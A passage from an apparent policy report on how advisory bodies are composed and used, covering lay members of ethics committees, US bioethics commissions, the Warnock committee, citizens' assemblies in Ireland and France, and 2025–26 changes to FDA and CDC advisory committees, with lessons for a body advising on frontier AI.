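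These measures worked best at the tables. In the public sessions, politicians usually got to the microphone first. Some citizens also noticed politicians using "subtle ways" to influence the tables, such as advising the note-taker on how to sum up the discussion. Organisers could guard against this by reading each summary back to the table before anyone hands it in.

Secret ballots also have a drawback, because they would have prevented researchers from comparing the votes of FDA committee members with and without industry ties. The choice should probably depend on who is voting. A secret ballot protects citizens who serve once and answer to nobody, but the public has good reason to see how an expert with consulting clients voted.

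Other designs reduce the politicians' role. Parliamentary committees in Brussels mix 45 citizens with 15 politicians, so politicians hold a quarter of the seats, compared with a third in Ireland. Carson describes a proposal for New South Wales in which politicians would attend only the beginning and the end. In Southampton, a few councillors made citizens feel dominated, which suggests that cutting the number of politicians is not enough. Hearing the people with the most at stake as witnesses, and keeping them out of the small-table discussions, would address the problem more directly. For AI, developers' staff could answer the members' questions in public and leave before the discussion starts.

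### Lay members of research ethics committees

Laypeople outnumber experts in citizens' assemblies, but research ethics committees, which decide whether planned studies on people may go ahead, often have only one or two lay members among scientists and doctors. Although these committees have more power than an advisory body, they are the best-studied example of a lone lay member among experts. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research* gives the minimum requirements around 2010 as one lay member in the United States and Canada, two in Finland, and a third of the committee in England. UK committees now have more than 900 members, of whom more than 280 are lay, according to the Health Research Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies*.

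*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 17 committee meetings at large American medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. These committees assign a few members to study each application closely and lead the discussion. Community members rarely took the leading role and were hesitant about it. As second or third reviewers, they contributed less than other members in those positions. But when an application had been assigned to someone else, they participated markedly more than other unassigned members, and talked more about what the consent form told patients.

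How much a lay member speaks therefore depends partly on the job the committee gives them. Lay members can speak confidently about whether a patient would understand a consent form, but opening the discussion of a cancer trial is harder because they must summarise its design in front of people who run such trials. On the FDA's device panels, the mixed group of engineers, ethicists and other specialists also spoke less than the physicians, so scientific training does not entirely remove the difficulty.

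Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, found a similar pattern across 38 studies from around the world. Scientists and doctors tend to dominate, while most lay members concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. One study compared lay committee members with members of separate community advisory boards. The committee members said they lacked expertise, but the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities. Collins and Evans would say the advisory board members were right. It may also help that nobody on a community board is there as the "non-scientist".

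Lay members evidently change consent forms, which matters to patients, but it is still unclear whether they change the committees' decisions to approve or reject applications. Of the 38 studies, 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies, which mostly show what members think of the process. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members makes a committee effective. Researchers could test this fairly simply by sending the same applications to committees with one, three and five lay members and comparing the decisions.

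Lay members may fare better when a committee has more than one of them. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 non-scientists on 14 committees at the US National Institutes of Health, two per committee on average, felt that their colleagues listened to them. Lay members at academic medical centres felt poorly prepared and not respected. Better training or treatment at the institutes may also explain the difference.

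Lay members also need time to learn how a committee works, and committees often make the decisions that most need lay input while those members are still learning. Groups that write clinical guidelines begin by choosing which outcomes to count, such as longer life, less pain or fewer hospital visits. Patients have at least as good a claim as doctors to say which of these matters most. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* reports that lay members were often silent at these early meetings and did not think the choice was part of their role. One said it took her about nine months to understand the process. A body advising on AI faces a similar choice about which harms to test for, and could postpone it until its lay members had sat through a complete review of an earlier model.

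## Whose advice governments used: bioethics commissions and citizens' assemblies

Lay members can persuade the rest of a committee and still have no effect on policy if the government ignores the report. Officials and legislators usually decide whether to follow advice, and in some countries voters do. Bioethics commissions and citizens' assemblies have had mixed results with all three groups. Often one recommendation became law within months while another from the same body was never acted on. Comparing the two is a fairly good way to find out what makes governments act.

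### One commission and its ten reports

In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had spent forty years observing Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Congress responded with the *National Research Act* (1974), which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and gave researchers exactly five of its eleven seats. The commission worked until 1978. Its members included an obstetrician, a behavioural biologist, a bioethicist, a law professor and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1979). The researchers were one vote short of a majority, but most of the other members were lawyers or academics.

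The commission had to start with research on fetuses, perhaps the hardest of its subjects. The Act gave the members four months to advise on it, and barred the health department from funding most research on living fetuses until they had done so. The members included Kenneth Ryan, the head of obstetrics at Harvard's medical school, and David Louisell, a law professor who strongly opposed abortion.

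*Bioethics Commissions* (Gray 1995), an account by a former staff member, describes how the commission's members worked together. They met for two days every month and had dinner together on the Friday. They elected their own chairman, Ryan. Within a few months they asked their executive director to resign because he also worked for the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research they were judging. They often went through staff drafts line by line, and they published dissents instead of making the recommendations vague enough for everyone to sign. They cared more about finding recommendations they could agree on than about arguing for them rigorously. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, later similarly observed that members who disagreed about principles often agreed about particular cases.

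The members proposed allowing research that could not help the fetus if the risk was minimal. They dealt with part of their disagreement by proposing that a national ethics board review studies that raised special problems because of a planned abortion. Louisell dissented, but the department issued rules in August 1975 and the ban ended. The department set up a board in 1978 but soon closed it because it needed the money elsewhere.

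Research on children divided people in much the same way. Some thought nobody should enrol a child in a study that could not benefit that child, while doctors wanted to learn about childhood diseases. The commission proposed that parents could agree to a study with no benefit to their child if the risk was minimal, or slightly higher if the study might explain the child's own illness. Children old enough to understand would also have to agree, which the commission called "assent" to distinguish it from legal consent. Federal rules have followed these risk limits fairly closely since 1983.

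The commission's best-known work, the Belmont Report of 1978, set out three ethical principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice these mean getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing subjects fairly. The health department, now called HHS, says it revised its rules on human subjects in the late 1970s and early 1980s based on the commission's work.

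Other reports had much less effect. In 1993 Gray asked former members and senior staff which of the ten reports had a critical impact on public policy and which had gone unused, and twelve people replied.

| Report | Critical impact on policy | Collecting dust |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the fetus | 11 | 1 |
| Institutional review boards (research ethics committees) | 10 | 0 |
| Belmont Report | 9 | 0 |
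| Research involving children | 7 | 0 |
| Research involving prisoners | 6 | 0 |
| Psychosurgery | 4 | 7 |
| Public access to research proposals | 2 | 6 |
| Research on people in mental institutions | 2 | 4 |
| Special study of advances in research | 0 | 8 |
| Ethics of government health services | 0 | 10 |

These are the memories of twelve insiders fifteen years later, but Gray's counts of citations in court cases and journals point to a similar order.

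The commission had the same chairman and nearly the same members throughout, so its mix of experts and laypeople cannot by itself explain why the Belmont Report is famous and the special study is forgotten. The successful reports dealt with research on people, which the members knew about and the department could regulate. The special study was supposed to cover the implications of biomedical and behavioural research in general. No member took much interest in it, a contractor did much of the work, and the commission's own text was ten pages long.

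The Act also required the department to publish each recommendation within 60 days, decide within another 180 whether to act, and explain any refusal. These requirements probably helped. The commission's successor, the President's Commission of 1980–83, had no such guarantee, and its former staff gave that as one reason its report on compensating injured research subjects led to no action. But even with the duty to reply, the department never adopted the rules it proposed in response to the National Commission's report on people in mental institutions. No influential group was pressing for them, and other agencies paid for most of the research.

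### Fourteen days

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policy on fertility treatment and embryo research. The plan was for 15 other members, including doctors, lawyers and people with "lay" and religious viewpoints (Hansard, 1982). By the time the committee reported, it also had scientists, social workers and a theologian (Hansard, 1984).

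Some members thought all research on human embryos was wrong, and others saw little wrong with experiments on a ball of cells. Franklin, a sociologist who has studied the committee's archives, traces their solution to a meeting on 9 November 1983. They chose the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about two weeks after fertilisation and shows where the body's axis will be. Embryos rarely split into twins after that, so the streak arguably marks the point where one individual begins. The committee could have chosen another biological marker. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form.

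The committee expressed the limit as a number of days, 14 from fertilisation. An inspector can check a date even if embryologists disagree about whether a streak has appeared. In interview extracts published by BioEdge, Warnock called the cut-off "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". She had kept Parliament in mind throughout, writing in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that "at no time could we allow ourselves to indulge in idealism" and that some members found this hard to accept.

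The rule gave a majority something to vote for and reassured people who feared that research would have no limit. It did not settle the moral argument, since three members published a dissent rejecting all embryo research.

Parliament still took six years to adopt the report's advice. In February 1985, seven months after the report, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. The government then consulted the public, and in 1990 it offered Parliament two versions of the clause, one allowing research for up to 14 days and the other banning it. The Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193. By then scientists and patients had campaigned for five years, and doctors had just begun testing embryos to help couples avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. Hammond Browning (2015), in *Ethics, embryos and evidence*, notes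 that the report still forms the basis of UK law on embryo research.

Parliament acted much faster on surrogacy. In January 1985 a British woman gave birth to a baby she had carried for another couple through a commercial agency, and newspapers covered the case heavily. Parliament banned commercial agencies that summer. The committee had also wanted to ban non-profit agencies, but ministers adopted only the part of its advice that the scandal had made urgent.

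### The President's Council on Bioethics

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that he would limit federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. In the same speech, he announced a council to advise him on bioethics. The council came too late to influence the funding decision, though most people expected it to.

The Council had 18 members, including scientists, doctors, philosophers, lawyers and the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer. Its chairman, Leon Kass, was a doctor and philosopher who had argued against human cloning for years. The order that created it told members to set out competing moral positions fully, without "an overriding concern to find consensus", whereas Warnock and Ryan had aimed mainly for agreement.

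In July 2002 the Council reported on cloning. Its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce a child. On cloning embryos for research, ten members backed a four-year moratorium and seven would have allowed the work under regulation. Some of the ten wanted a permanent ban and accepted the moratorium as a compromise. Neither side in Congress had much reason to accept that compromise. Opponents of the research wanted a ban, and supporters could carry on with private money as long as no law passed. Congress enacted neither a ban nor a moratorium. It did not even pass a separate law against cloning to produce a child, because opponents of research cloning insisted on banning both together.

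The Council's membership then became a subject of dispute. In February 2004 the White House did not reappoint Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, or William May, an ethicist. Both had often disagreed with Kass's majority. The three new members were a surgeon and two political scientists, and critics expected all three to be more sympathetic to the majority. Blackburn said she lost her seat because of her views, and about 170 scientists and ethicists signed a letter of protest. Kass denied that politics played any part. Whatever the reason, the replacements made the Council's later advice on embryos easier to dismiss.

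The President's Council on Bioethics had a little more success with narrower advice. In 2004 its members agreed unanimously on several limits to reproductive technology, including a ban on starting a pregnancy for any purpose other than having a child. In 2006 Congress passed a law that overlapped with this advice, banning the use of tissue from fetuses conceived to supply it. President Obama closed the Council in 2009. A White House spokesman called it "a philosophically leaning advisory group" and said its successor would offer practical policy options.

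The Council's defenders could reply that it did what its founding order asked, and that its long reports on ageing and human enhancement are still worth reading. Uptake of its advice is a poor measure of a body whose job was to clarify an argument. But the Council also lacked protection that the National Commission had. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that neither this council nor President Clinton's commission had much of what an independent body needs, such as long tenure, a strong staff, an adequate research budget and bipartisan support. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Bioethics Panel* points out that the chairs of such bodies typically have no White House office and no authority over the agencies whose rules they want to change.

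### Referendums in Canada and Ireland

Some governments let voters decide whether to adopt an assembly's advice. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens, nearly all of them chosen by lot, to review how the province elected its parliament, and the government promised a referendum on whatever they proposed. Ontario followed with a similar assembly two years later. Both assemblies recommended a new voting system, and both proposals failed in referendums, though British Columbia's won 58% of the vote, just short of the 60% its government required.

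Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, and a simple majority is enough. The table compares the results with those in Canada.

| Proposal that followed an assembly | Voted yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system (2005) | 58% | Failed, needed 60% |
| Ontario, voting system (2007) | 37% | Failed |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage (2015) | 62% | Passed |
| Ireland, lower minimum age for president (2015) | 27% | Failed |
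| Ireland, abortion (2018) | 66% | Passed |
| Ireland, removal of blasphemy offence (2018) | 65% | Passed |
| Ireland, definition of the family (2024) | 32% | Failed |
| Ireland, recognition of care (2024) | 26% | Failed |

British Columbia's proposal would have passed under Irish rules. The three successful Irish proposals would still have passed if they had faced British Columbia's rules. But the threshold was not the only obstacle in British Columbia, where support fell to 39% in a second vote in 2009.

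On the same day in May 2015, Ireland voted on two changes recommended by the same convention members, who included politicians. Same-sex marriage, which had a long campaign behind it and the support of most parties, passed. The change to the president's minimum age lost by almost three to one. Few people had heard about it before they reached the polling station, according to *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2020). The convention's membership cannot explain the different results, because it was the same for both proposals.

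Courant warns against giving assemblies too much credit for the successes. Opinion polls already showed that most Irish voters wanted to allow abortion in some circumstances. The 2016–18 assembly went further than the public seemed to want, with 64% of members supporting abortion without restriction as to reason. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, doubted that the country would go that far. A parliamentary committee limited the proposal to the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, and the government published an outline of the law before the referendum, so voters knew roughly what law would follow a "yes" vote. The assembly had shown politicians that ordinary people could hear the arguments and still choose a liberal law. But the country had also become less religious, and campaigners had spent years demanding a referendum.

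Ministers ignored much of the other advice. The convention of 2012–14 made about 40 recommendations on ten subjects. Three of the recommendations had gone to a referendum by the end of 2018, and the government rejected outright the two on economic, social and cultural rights.

Saintraint and Suiter, in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, interviewed 13 Irish politicians in 2023 about why they use assemblies. Parties negotiating a coalition can refer a question that divides them to an assembly and move on. In 2016 an independent, Katherine Zappone, made action on the abortion ban a condition of supporting a minority government, and the Greens got climate change added to the assembly's agenda while in opposition. Assemblies also give large parties with divided members some political cover. A minister can present a risky policy as the assembly's idea, or drop an unwelcome one on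 the grounds that its members were not elected. Some politicians from smaller parties preferred to keep their favourite policies out of assemblies, which might delay or change them.

These motives help to explain why ministers took up the advice on marriage and abortion. Their parties were split on both issues, and letting the public decide was a relief. The motives also suggest that the Irish record reflects which questions politicians chose to hand over as much as the quality of the assemblies.

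The proposals that failed in 2024 followed an assembly on gender equality, but their wording differed from what the assembly had recommended. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support it, and some campaigners for carers and disabled people opposed the change partly for that reason. Saintraint and Suiter say there are many other explanations for the result, so the defeat does not show that the assembly's wording would have won.

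### How many of the 149 proposals France adopted

President Macron promised France's climate convention that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. To make this possible, a committee of lawyers helped the citizens turn their policies into draft articles of law and amendments to existing codes, so officials could not easily complain that the proposals were too vague to use. Few citizens' assemblies have had as much help with legal drafting.

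Eight days after the convention finished in June 2020, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals (98%). He refused a tax on company dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre compared the proposals with what the government had done or put before parliament. It found that the government had adopted 10% of them unchanged, modified or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%. A month earlier, the members had met again and scored the government's use of their work at 3.3 out of 10.

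The counts differ so much mainly because Macron was announcing what he intended to pursue, while Reporterre was checking texts and treated a proposal as taken up only if its substance survived. Counting the modified proposals as adopted would raise Reporterre's figure from 10% to 47%. Its journalists had environmental sympathies and may have been strict, but a strict test was reasonable because the government had promised to apply no filter.

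Assessments of the convention's influence depend heavily on how they treat partly adopted proposals, such as the one on air travel. The convention wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a reasonably priced low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. The climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice stopped flights on three routes. A minister can truthfully say that France banned short flights because of the convention, and a member that the government dropped most of the proposal. Similarly, the convention asked for a crime of "ecocide", and the law created a lesser offence with the same name.

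The percentage of proposals adopted also gives large and small measures equal weight. One proposal might concern the energy efficiency of every home in France, and another an information campaign. A government could adopt a hundred small measures, report a high percentage and still miss most of the emission cuts the convention wanted. An estimate of the tonnes of carbon dioxide saved would be more informative, but it would require assumptions about what would have happened without the convention.

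The convention asked for referendums on only two subjects, the constitution and ecocide. Macron promised one on adding climate protection to the constitution's first article. Both houses of parliament must pass a French constitutional amendment in identical wording before it can go to a referendum, and the Senate would not accept wording that said the state "guarantees" the protection of the environment. The government abandoned the amendment in July 2021.

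Drafting the proposals as legal text therefore removed one excuse for not acting on them, but it did not create a majority for them. It may even have made the losses easier to see, since anyone could compare the citizens' article with the government's.

### Whether the public cares who gave the advice

Supporters of lay majorities often say that people accept advice more readily when it comes from people like themselves. Researchers tested part of this claim in Luxembourg in 2022, while a climate assembly of 60 people was meeting. They randomly divided about 2,250 survey respondents into seven groups. One group read only a short description of the assembly. The other groups each also read one true fact about its members, such as that 40% had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population, or that 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. All respondents then rated,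 from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to accept the recommendations of a similar assembly.

The group given no extra information averaged 6.2. None of the six facts changed the average by more than chance could explain. Only one fact showed a perfect match, with Luxembourg citizens who held no other nationality making up 53% of both the assembly and the population. The group given that fact averaged 6.3.

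Some subgroups did react. In an earlier round of the survey, 44% of respondents had said they were willing to accept such an assembly's outcomes. They became less willing when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many government supporters or too many people who put the environment ahead of the economy. Among everyone else, learning that the assembly matched the population on nationality raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. People seemed to respond to information that contradicted what they already thought.

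The subgroup results are suggestive at best. The second group, which the researchers called sceptics, included anyone who was undecided, and it scored 5.9 even without extra information. Testing six facts in two groups gave twelve comparisons, so one apparent effect could easily be luck, though four are harder to dismiss.

Respondents did not mainly want to see people like themselves on the advisory body. On hearing that people with little education were short of seats, respondents with little education did not react, but acceptance among highly educated respondents fell by almost a full point. Perhaps the highly educated assumed that someone would represent them anyway and noticed unfairness to others.

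The assembly had not yet published its recommendations when respondents answered. The Luxembourg study also did not compare citizens with experts, so it cannot show whether people would prefer a lay panel's advice on a technical subject. In other experiments, mostly with invented assemblies, people rated a decision more favourably if citizens had discussed it first, but whether they liked the decision mattered more.

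An advisory body's membership cannot affect public acceptance if people have never heard of the body. When Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage, only 12% could correctly answer all four survey questions about the convention that had recommended it. By the abortion referendum, 66% had heard of the assembly. Courant reports that knowing about the assembly made people significantly more likely to vote "yes", but how much they trusted it did not affect their vote. People who follow politics closely might have both known more and been more liberal, which would also produce a link between knowledge and voting "yes".

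### Testing the explanations

The table compares some of these cases. The judgements in the third and fourth columns are rough, and "pressure to decide" means that inaction had become damaging to the government.

| Advice | Members | Narrow question | Pressure to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, research on fetuses (1975) | Researchers, lawyers, ethicists | Yes | Strong | Rules within months |
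| US, research in mental institutions (1978) | The same | Yes | Weak | Proposed rules, never adopted |
| UK, embryo research (1984) | Professionals and lay members | Yes | Weak at first | Law after six years |
| US, cloning for research (2002) | Scientists, philosophers, lawyers | Yes | Weak | No law |
| Ireland, president's age (2013) | Citizens and politicians | Yes | Weak | Voters rejected it |
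| Ireland, abortion (2017) | Citizens | Yes | Strong | Constitution changed the next year |
| France, climate (2020) | Citizens | No | Strong, then weaker | Mostly weakened or rejected |

A narrow question seems to help, mainly by making an answer easier to use if somebody wants one, but it is not enough, since four of the six bodies that had one waited years for government action or got none. A precise mandate is an even weaker explanation. France's convention had a numerical target, to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. The target was so large that members had to propose changes to housing, transport, food and work at the same time, which gave every affected ministry and industry a reason to object to something. The most influential report of the US President's Commission, on when to stop treatment that keeps a dying patient alive, was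 outside its original mandate. The commission chose the subject itself while working on the definition of death, at a time when courts had little guidance on it.

Drafting support has achieved little in France, and the Warnock committee managed without it. Such support is probably more useful after a political decision in principle, as with the Irish abortion law, than before one.

Pressure to decide is the explanation that best fits the cases in the table. Congress had stopped fetal research until the commission reported, so scientists, their opponents and the department all needed an answer. Abortion had become a problem that Irish governments could neither solve nor avoid. Macron had faced months of street protests when he set up the convention, but by the time he had to pass its proposals the country was in a pandemic and a recession. However, this explanation is also the easiest to fit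 after the event, because anyone can look at advice that a government adopted and conclude that the time was right. A fairer test would have someone rate the pressure to decide in dozens of cases before the results were known, including cases with obscure bodies, because famous ones overstate how often advice succeeds.

Membership explains the least of the difference between outcomes, because bodies with unchanged members had both successes and failures. It still matters, though. Members need to care about the question, as the National Commission's special study showed, and they need to include enough opponents to make a compromise credible. Louisell's presence made it harder to dismiss the fetal research rules as written to suit researchers, and after Blackburn left, critics could more easily call the President's Council a White House committee. If the existing members all come from one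 side, adding laypeople or dissenting experts can help.

The 14-day rule may be the most useful precedent here for a body advising on frontier AI. People who could not agree on the moral status of an embryo agreed on a limit that an inspector could check. Members of an AI body might similarly disagree about the chance of catastrophe but agree that nobody may release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a listed dangerous task. However, AI models and the tests for them change every few months, whereas embryos always develop on the same timetable. A limit based on one test or one amount of training computation could be obsolete before a parliament voted on it. The body would do better to propose a principle for the law and a number that someone keeps up to date, and to deliver both while a government is deciding on a release.

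## Who appoints the body and who can ignore it

Whoever sets up an advisory body usually chooses its members, writes its questions, decides whether to consult it, and can close it. Some people think the debate should start with these powers rather than with the mix of experts and laypeople. In their view, the powers largely determine the advice, and an authority that holds all of them can get the answer it wants from either group.

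Suppose that a fifth of the specialists in a field want the FDA to drop a safety warning. A panel of twelve specialists drawn by lot would have a majority for dropping it only about once in 250 draws. An official choosing from a list of a hundred could fill all twelve seats with people who held that view, and all of them would be experts. A rule that half the members must be laypeople would not stop the official, because there are far more laypeople to choose from. The official could also ask a fair panel a question likely to get a convenient answer. Most specialists might agree that some patients would be better off without the warning, but that does not mean the FDA should remove it.

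The record of older bodies partly fits this view. US medical boards with more staff and independence disciplined more doctors. The share of public members made no detectable difference to this. The National Commission of the 1970s kept nearly the same members throughout, yet some of its reports became federal rules and others were not acted on.

But officials handpick members because it matters who they are. A more careful version of the argument is that the choice of individuals matters more than the ratio of experts to laypeople, and that neither matters much if nobody has to ask for the advice or respond to it. US health agencies have been a harsh test of this version since 2025.

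### Fewer questions for FDA committees

The US health department had 273 advisory committees at the start of 2025 and closed 75 of them that year, according to *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, a report from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that often testifies at FDA meetings. Forty-nine of the closed committees were at the National Institutes of Health, and most of those scored grant applications. The FDA lost four of its 33 committees (counting its many medical device panels as one). Three covered arthritis, medical imaging drugs and pharmaceutical science, and the fourth was the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, made up of patients, carers and people from patient groups.

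The closures therefore affected both expert and lay committees, and even a committee with a good record could be closed. The CDC's committee on hospital infections had made 540 recommendations since 1991, and the CDC had put 90% of them into its guidelines, a share few advisory bodies can match. The department closed the committee in March 2025.

The surviving FDA committees met less often. Public Citizen counted 46 meeting days in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The agency had already been consulting its committees less for years, seeking their advice on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6% in 2021.

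In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He said that the meetings took a tremendous amount of work and that the FDA had begun publishing its letters explaining why it declined a drug. He preferred to ask committees general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in trials of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. That idea has some merit, because one good answer would serve many companies' trials.

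But the letters are a poor substitute for the meetings. Peter Lurie, the former FDA official, pointed out that the agency uses a letter to explain a decision it has already made, while a committee can still influence the decision. The letters also do not cover the drugs the FDA approves, which are the ones that could harm patients. Tidmarsh later appeared to soften his remarks, and he left the agency that November.

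Before Marty Makary became FDA commissioner in 2025, he wanted the agency to hold more advisory committee meetings. In 2022, when it approved Covid boosters for adolescents without consulting its vaccine committee, he called the decision "a slap in the face to science." His case suggests that people value these committees less once they run the agency.

The FDA may also have become more willing to overrule the committees it did consult. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the agency went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. This is weak evidence of a change, because at the earlier rate, three or more disagreements out of seven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer.

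An agency can also weaken a committee's expertise without dismissing anyone. In May 2025 the FDA's cancer drug committee reviewed four applications in one session. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had prevented the agency from recruiting temporary members who specialised in the diseases under review. A required ratio of expert to lay seats would not have prevented this, because a specialist in a different cancer would still count as an expert.

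### Panels that advise one person at a time

While its committees met less often, the FDA began holding "expert panels". Public Citizen lists six between May 2025 and February 2026, on talc, infant formula, hormone therapy for menopause, antidepressants in pregnancy, testosterone and food allergies.

Before the menopause panel met in July 2025, Makary had wanted the FDA to remove the boxed warnings on hormone products. The panellists gave short presentations, followed by a discussion and a closed session. The FDA did not let the public testify, and it recorded no conflict-of-interest statements for the panellists. In November it asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. The change may have been justified, but the panel is weak evidence for it, because people who attended or studied the event said the agency had chosen members who already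 agreed.

Joseph Daval, who led the study of FDA votes up to 2021, and Aaron Kesselheim, a colleague at Harvard Medical School, think the FDA's recent expert panels may break the law (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires public notice, open meetings and published documents when an agency seeks advice from an outside group. But in 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act applies only when an agency asks people for advice as a group, not as individuals. The FDA's website says individual panellists may offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim suspect the agency chose those words to stay outside the Act.

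They argue that a court could see through this, because the panels look like advisory committees and lend decisions the same legitimacy. They also note that the law requires the FDA to hold committee meetings on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals", which it can hardly do if it stops holding them. Genevieve Kanter, who studied the representatives' ties to drug companies, said FDA-watchers generally agreed the panels were probably unlawful. But she doubted anyone had enough to gain from suing, and thought a successful lawsuit would bring small improvements in procedure but would not stop the agency from using panels to support decisions it had already made.

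The loophole also makes a committee much less useful. Studies of FDA transcripts suggest that members reach better judgements by questioning each other. When a panel avoids answering as a group, its members are no longer under pressure to resolve their disagreements, and they never hold a vote that the agency would have to explain ignoring.

The FDA has since resumed some ordinary meetings. On 30 April 2026 it was due to ask its cancer committee about two AstraZeneca drugs, one for breast cancer and one for prostate cancer. This would be the first committee meeting on a drug application since July 2025, when members voted 10–1 that there was insufficient evidence for using the antipsychotic Rexulti to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. The agency then rejected that application. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* quotes a consultant, Rob Albarano, who thought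 one day of meetings did not yet show a lasting change. The FDA also scheduled its vaccine committee to consider a new mRNA flu vaccine on 18 June. Two meeting dates do not restore the earlier pace, but they show that the agency still wanted outside advice on some products.

### New members for the vaccine committee

Health Secretary Kennedy kept ACIP, the committee that recommends vaccines to the CDC, but replaced all its members. Besides citing conflicts of interest, his department complained that the previous administration had appointed every member and that the new one could not have appointed a majority until 2028. An elected government has some claim to choose its advisers, but members usually serve overlapping terms so that no single government can replace them all at once. Letting a secretary dismiss everyone defeats that purpose.

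Kennedy also ended outside medical organisations' participation in the committee's working groups, which review the evidence before members vote, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). Some of the new members had taken public positions on vaccines. Critics complained that one had claimed, without supporting evidence, that Covid vaccines cause miscarriages (AJMC, 2026).

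The committee soon changed its advice. By the end of 2025 it had recommended against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Spencer Fane's *Judge pauses overhaul of vaccine committee and recommendations*. It had also stopped routinely recommending Covid vaccines and the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, leaving the decision to discussion between doctors and patients or parents, and had voted to remove thimerosal, a preservative, from flu vaccines.

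In January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, without consulting the new committee. The change followed a request from the president and advice from three senior health officials, none of whom worked for the CDC. So a government may ignore even a committee it recently picked. At a hearing on the case, Judge Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches with measles patients, and the government's lawyer said it could not.

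In March Murphy suspended the January changes, 13 of the new committee's 15 appointments and the committee's votes, which included the one on thimerosal, according to Medical Economics (2026). In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the Justice Department lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue against suspending the appointments. They say the committee's advice binds nobody until the CDC's director adopts it, so any harm to doctors, such as unused doses or changes in billing, comes from the director's decision rather than the committee's membership. Murphy had reasoned that Congress required balance so that people directly affected by a committee's work would have some representation on it, and that ignoring the requirement therefore injures them.

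Whatever its legal merits, the government's argument understates the committee's practical importance. US law ties private insurance, the children's vaccine programme, Medicaid and veterans' benefits to ACIP's recommendations. Because of these ties, a director can reject the committee's advice but cannot easily do without it. They probably also made the committee more worth controlling. A government that wants to give an AI advisory body more influence should therefore protect appointments to that body at the same time.

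Murphy's remedy also caused problems. The government had argued that he should suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. Suspending four of the nine members without meaningful vaccine experience would have given experienced members six of the eleven remaining seats. He suspended 13 because he thought the whole appointment process was tainted, and that left the committee with too few members to act. Woodward and Zorn said it could not add newly licensed vaccines for flu, Covid or RSV, a common lung infection, to the schedule for the coming winter. Kennedy could have tried to fill the seats with recognised vaccine specialists, but the government said it feared the court would block new members too. At the October hearing, Raymond reported that the committee would probably have to cancel a third meeting.

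Kennedy has remade other committees in less visible ways. In January 2026 his department named 21 new members to the committee that coordinates autism research, and Public Citizen cites a report that at least eight of them believe, against the evidence, that vaccines cause autism. The same month he appointed a new chair and ten members to the advisory council on Alzheimer's disease, many of them from Florida. One was a woman with Alzheimer's who had taken part in a trial of aducanumab. She brings experience the council's scientists may lack, but Kennedy chose her too, so giving patients a seat does not by itself limit his control.

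In response, some scientists have set up their own bodies. In March 2026, autism researchers and advocates formed an independent committee and planned to meet on the same day as the government's committee. Such a group can choose its own members and questions, but officials don't have to read its report.

### What AI companies have set up

AI companies have more freedom than a US agency, because no law requires a company's advisory body to be balanced or to meet in public. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) gives the sizes of the first three of the five bodies in the table.

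| Body | Members | Formal powers |
|---|---|---|
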